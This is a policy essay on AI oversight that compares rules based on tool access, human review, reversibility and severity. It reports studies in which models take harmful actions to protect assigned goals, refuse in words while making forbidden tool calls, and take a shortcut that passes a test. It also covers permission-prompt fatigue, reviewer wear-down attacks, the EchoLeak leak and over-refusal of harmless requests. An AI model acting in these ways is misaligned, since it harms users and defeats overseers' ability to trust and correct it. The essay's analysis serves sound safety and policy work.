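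The same reports suggest that people notice an agent's damage fairly quickly. In the reports that covered this, 83% of users noticed at once. That figure is probably too high, since people can't report a loss they haven't noticed, but a missing folder is surely easier to spot than a false sentence.

### Words and tool calls

Models may also behave worse when they can act. In *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (November 2026), Jaipersaud and Creager gave a model 94 fictional dilemmas in which it could preserve an assigned goal only by doing something harmful. The model chose the harmful action in 47.8% of responses when it described its next step in a sentence, and in 73.8% when it had to make a tool call instead, choosing from a list of five. The scenarios were otherwise the same.

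The difference is large, but it comes from one older model, Qwen2.5-32B. Both versions also asked the model what it would do itself, rather than what it would advise a user to do. The study therefore compares two ways of responding, not chat models with agents.

The rate fell when the researchers made the task more like an agent's real work by putting the same dilemmas into a simulated mailbox, where the model could take several steps. The model chose harm in 45.3% of runs when the prompt stated that the harmful action was the only way to preserve the goal. That dropped to 25.4% when the model had to work this out, and to 2.8% when it also had to find the relevant emails. The last figure offers limited reassurance because the model never reached a decision either way in 84% of those runs. A more capable model would presumably find the emails more often, and we can't tell from this study what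 it would do then.

*Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) supports the same concern with more models. It tested five open models on matched requests, some in plain chat and some with tools available. Of the harmful requests that a model had refused in chat, between 10% and 52%, depending on the model, led to an unsafe tool call when tools were available. Safety instructions reduced this share in all five models, from 25% to 3% in one but only from 25% to 23% in another. The requests with tools also named particular tools, so the wording changed along with the ability to act.

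Some models refuse a request in words while making the forbidden tool call anyway. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested six leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, with simulated tools, and all six sometimes did this. In *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026), which used open models, about a third of the harmful calls came with a written refusal in the same turn. A text-only test would have recorded those cases as successful refusals. This is a good reason to test agents' actions separately, wherever regulators draw the line.

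### What policing text would cost

A false alarm over a tool call usually means an extra click or a short delay for the user, while a false alarm over text can leave them without the answer. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian mention two test sets, XSTest and OR-Bench, which measure how often models refuse harmless requests because they resemble dangerous ones. For example, a nurse who wants to stay well below the lethal dose of a sedative might ask what dose would kill a patient, in nearly the same words a poisoner would use.

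Checking text also threatens privacy. Software can often judge whether a command to delete a file is safe by looking at the command and a few facts about the computer. To judge whether a conversation is feeding a delusion, a company may have to go through months of messages, some of them about things the user has told nobody else. If it stores those messages for review, they can leak, as shared ChatGPT conversations did in 2025.

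Lost expression is the hardest harm from oversight to measure. A novelist may need to write a convincing poisoning scene, and a teenager may want to write a poem about death without alerting a parent. No company can count the questions that people decide not to ask because they think someone is watching. Oversight also creates a political danger, because a government that can order companies to block hazardous text could later order them to block text that merely embarrasses it.

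These drawbacks are a good argument for lighter rules on most text, and they would remain even if everyone agreed that text can do irreversible harm.

### People as a safeguard

A person can carry out an instruction as faithfully as a program does. This weakens the case for a rule based on tool access, which assumes that text is safer because a person must act on it before it has an effect. A patient who trusts a schedule for reducing a medicine may follow it exactly, and the delay before each dose is useful only if something makes the patient doubt the schedule.

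Permission prompts can fail badly as a safeguard. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks with an agent. The researchers replaced the text of a permission prompt with an obviously dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

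Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful. But an independent experiment supports the same conclusion. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), people who approved actions one at a time accepted 40% of those that overstepped the task. People who wrote their own permission rules in advance did no better, and in the first sample of 94 participants they blocked 25 percentage points less of the overreach.

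Asking reviewers for approval more often can make oversight worse. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a reviewer who gets five requests with one who gets hundreds. After three hundred harmless requests, the second reviewer is likely to approve a malicious one out of habit. Attackers could exploit this, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes work by Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks designed to wear reviewers down.

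Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it shows them before starting work. A plan is ordinary prose about what the user wants, while a permission prompt may be a line of code. The higher rejection rate for plans is mildly encouraging for chat models, whose answers look more like plans. However, people may reject a plan because they dislike it, not because they found a mistake, and a patient can easily like a schedule that is wrong.

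The research institute Data & Society looked at what reviewers need. For Passi and Singh, in *The Oversight Fallacy*, published in July 2026, the researchers did fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests how well agents do routine research. They conclude that effective oversight has four components:

- knowledge of what the system can do and how it fails
- observation of what it is doing
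- control over how it works
- intervention in time to prevent serious consequences

Intervention depends on the other three. A pause button is little use to somebody who can't tell when to press it.

A laboratory case shows why observation matters. Scientists asked an agent to compare a group of fruit flies' speed with a light on and off. The agent's answer fell within the expected range, so it passed the test. When the team reviewed its steps, they found that it had used one fly, whose speed happened to be close to the average, to represent the whole group. With different data, the same shortcut could have given a badly wrong answer.

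Passi and Singh warn that the people assigned to supervise agents can become "moral crumple zones", who take the blame for failures they had no real power to prevent. Their study concerns agents, which they contrast with chatbots, so it isn't evidence about how people read chat answers. But their four components help explain the warfarin example, where the patient has observation and control but not the knowledge he would need to intervene.

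### Four possible rules

Regulators and companies could decide which outputs get strict oversight in at least four ways:

- **Tool access.** Strict oversight applies to any system that can make tool calls.
- **Human review.** It applies when no person sees an output before it takes effect.
- **Reversibility.** It applies when nobody could undo the effect.
- **Subject and severity.** It applies when an error or misuse in that subject could do grave harm, whether the output is text or an action.

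Existing laws and company frameworks mix these approaches. Separating them makes it easier to see which harms each would prevent. A line based on tool access or human review is simple to define, but one based on reversibility requires a way to sort outputs before they take effect.

### Reversibility classes for agents

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, published in November, offer the most detailed scheme so far. It has five classes, each with a suggested policy:

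| Class | What recovery would take | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | Nothing, because the action changes nothing outside the agent | Act freely |
| R1 | Putting back a saved earlier state that the agent can restore and no outsider has seen changed | Act, then tell the user |
| R2 | A known further step, at a limited cost, that leaves things acceptable | Ask, or use a budget approved in advance |
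| R3 | Another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time |
| R4 | Nothing would work | Never act without explicit authorisation |

Before an agent makes a tool call, a program looks up the tool and the details of the request, then assigns the call a class based on its worst effect. By default, the program pauses for approval at R2, R3 and R4, and leaves the user's existing permissions in place for R0 and R1. It treats unrecognised tools as R4. A company can lower an action's class by saving a copy of the affected file, but only if the program can confirm the copy before the agent acts.

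No such step can lower the class of a disclosure. Waghmare and Sufi point out that readers may still know what a deleted public message said, so a deliberate message to outsiders is R4 even if the website has a delete button. This is a more sensible way to classify the email that reveals a worker's HIV diagnosis than the four classes of Zhai and colleagues, under which any email is compensable. But an email that gives a client the wrong meeting time is also R4, although a two-line correction would fix it.

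The researchers tried the scheme on records of 2,158 agent runs. In 29 runs, they could match a successful attack to a particular action. Their program would have paused all 29 actions, while a simpler rule based on whether a call reads or writes data would have paused 18. Across 1,209 harmless runs, their program would have paused 1,904 times instead of 1,895.

All 11 extra catches came from treating a visit to a web page as a possible leak. This fits EchoLeak, in which a request for an image carried confidential details to an outsider. But the replay doesn't show that anybody would have refused the actions when asked, and the permission experiments suggest that many people wouldn't have.

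The classes are also hard to agree on. Sufi reviewed the project's draft labels with an AI system's help and rated 148 tools, but gave only 75 of them the same class as the draft. Most of the others got a stricter one. People disagree about recovery too. In *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents*, Li, CH-Wang and colleagues (2026) had pairs of people judge which of two plans would better repair the harm an agent had done. Their agreement was 0.15, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

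Even a successful undo of an agent's change can erase other people's work. When Waghmare and Sufi restored a saved copy of a file after someone else had edited it, the later edits were lost every time. A more careful method could remove the agent's change and keep the other person's, but only when the two edits were in different paragraphs.

Despite these difficulties, engineers can make many actions easier to reverse. PocketOS got its data back, apparently in full, and its hosting company then applied its 48-hour delay on deletions more widely, according to Tom's Hardware. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds an agent's changes until the user accepts them. Agents noticed and undid the damage in eight of 11 tasks with hidden side effects, and the user could still reject the changes in the other three. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners decide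 on permissions, recommends showing in the permission prompt whether the user could recover from an action.

### Six outputs under the four rules

A chat model that gives the wrong year for a battle should get little oversight, and under most rules it would. The exception is a rule based on tool access, because ChatGPT can now update a calendar. If that rule covered the whole product, ChatGPT's answers about battles would get the same strict oversight as its calendar changes. Applying the rule to each tool call instead would solve this.

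Suppose a chat model tells someone with epilepsy how to reduce their medicine, as the parents in the October 2026 lawsuit allege one did. The tool-access rule doesn't apply because the model only produces text. The patient satisfies the human-review rule by reading the schedule, unless the rule requires a reviewer who understands the medicine. A reversibility rule applies only if it covers what the reader may do next. A severity rule applies because stopping the medicine can be dangerous.

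A chat model might falsely accuse a real person of a crime. Somebody reads the answer, so the tool-access and human-review rules don't help, even though that reader usually can't tell that the accusation is false. Reversibility gives an unclear result because money can make up for a company's lost contract much better than for a neighbour's lost trust. A severity rule can require evidence before a model links a named person to a crime, but it will also delay or block true warnings.

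**Hazardous laboratory advice.** A chat model explains how to make a pathogen more dangerous. The user wants the answer and will not stop it, so relying on the user to review it is useless. Strict oversight is justified because the advice might contribute to many deaths and nobody can recall it, which gives a company reason to withhold it while learning more. Strict oversight also gets in the way of virologists with good reasons for asking.

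**Code that a user pastes.** A chat model writes a program to tidy a folder, and the program deletes the wrong files when the user runs it. The tool-access rule would apply only if an agent ran the code. Human review protects people who can read code. The reversibility rule works well if it covers code in answers, since software can often recognise commands that delete files. A severity rule may miss the risk because tidying a folder sounds harmless.

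An agent short of disk space might delete an old backup that turns out to be the only copy of a company's accounts. A rule based on tool access would put the deletion under strict oversight, and human review would require somebody to approve it, but that person might not notice the danger. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) notes that the information needed to judge an action may not be in the action itself, and a delete command doesn't show whether another copy exists. A rule based on reversibility works best here because it requires the program to look for another copy. A rule based on subject matter would probably miss the deletion unless the system knew what the backup contained.

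The table sets out how each rule fares, assuming that a company applies it to chat answers as well as actions where it can.

| Rule | Catches | Misses | Overburdens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool access | Backup deletion | Drug schedule, accusation, laboratory advice, pasted code | Trivia and other harmless answers from products with tools |
| Human review | Backup deletion, if the reviewer is alert | Drug schedule, accusation, laboratory advice, and code the user can't read | Reviewers who face hundreds of routine requests |
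| Reversibility | Backup deletion, laboratory advice, destructive code | Drug schedule, if the rule ignores what readers do; some accusations | Ordinary emails and posts that nobody can unsend |
| Subject and severity | Drug schedule, accusation, laboratory advice | Code and deletions that look routine | Students, patients, novelists and people giving true warnings |

Reversibility works well as a criterion for actions because a program can check for a backup or a refund policy. Applied literally to text, it would count everything a person reads as irreversible, including the wrong date for the battle, because nobody can unread it. A rule that covers the drug schedule but not the battle date has to depend on how readers might act and how badly they might be hurt, which makes it a rule about severity. Waghmare and Sufi themselves write that reversibility shouldn't replace an assessment of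 severity, since even an action that can be put right may do serious harm first.

### Combining action controls with severity

The table suggests using two rules together. Action controls would apply to every tool call, with the strictest checks on actions that are hard to reverse. Duties based on severity would apply to chat models and agents alike. The six outputs are a reasonable first test of this option.

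The trivia answer would pass without a check, even in a product with many tools, because the model makes no tool call and the subject isn't dangerous. The backup would survive if the program delayed the deletion or confirmed that another copy existed. For laboratory advice, companies could keep blocking requests and vetting users for access, as they already do.

Refusing every question about a schedule for reducing a medicine would be too restrictive, because some patients need to understand how their doctors will do it. A company could test its model on such questions before release, and train it to ask whether the prescriber has agreed to the change and to explain the risk of stopping too fast. For accusations, the company could be required to have its model check a source before linking a real person to a crime, and to test whether any correction made after a complaint has worked.

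Code that a user pastes from a chat answer is hard to classify, because it is only text until the user runs it. The simplest solution is to reuse the controls on agents. Anthropic's automated check already looks for irreversible or destructive commands from agents. A similar program could examine the code in a chat answer and put a plain warning above it, such as "this will permanently delete every file in the folder". The warning would help users who can't read code and would barely inconvenience experienced programmers.

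The combination handles all six outputs at least moderately well. It works less well for delusions, because each message may look mild while the harm builds up over months. An action control doesn't apply because there is no action to control, and a severity check on single answers would probably miss the pattern.

What counts most against the combined option is that severity often depends on facts that aren't in the text. The same schedule may be exactly what one patient's doctor ordered and fatal for another patient. A company has to guess, and because dangerous answers are rare, most of its alarms will be false, as with a test for a rare disease. Suppose that 1 in 10,000 answers about medicines contains a dangerous error. A checking program catches 90% of those errors and wrongly flags 1% of the sound answers. Out of a million answers, it would flag:

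100 × 0.9 = 90 dangerous answers

999,900 × 0.01 = 9,999 sound answers

That is about 111 false alarms for each real one. Refusing every flagged request would deny nearly 10,000 people a good answer to stop 90 bad ones. Some of those people might be in the same position as the father asking about his daughter's overdose, where a refusal is itself dangerous.

It is easier to tell when a rule based on tool calls applies, because the harness records whether the model made one. A critic could fairly object that the combined option adds a vague rule to a clear one. The vague rule might also expand, because legislators would be tempted to add another subject after each widely reported death. Companies afraid of penalties would then monitor more conversations and refuse more questions.

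I think this is a good reason to limit what severity duties can require, but not to drop them. If a flag sends the answer to a second program that compares it with a medical reference, the 10,000 people with sound answers wait a few seconds longer, and most still get them. Testing a model before release doesn't require anyone to read private conversations. Refusals make sense only for a short list of subjects, such as biological weapons, where one success could kill thousands of people. Even there, companies can block too much at first, as Anthropic did with the biology requests it later stopped blocking.

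This reply is weaker for emotional harm. A second program can check a dose against a reference book, but it has no similar way to check whether a user's neighbours are spying on them. To notice a growing delusion, a company has to follow the conversation over time, which involves the same loss of privacy that made people reluctant to police text.
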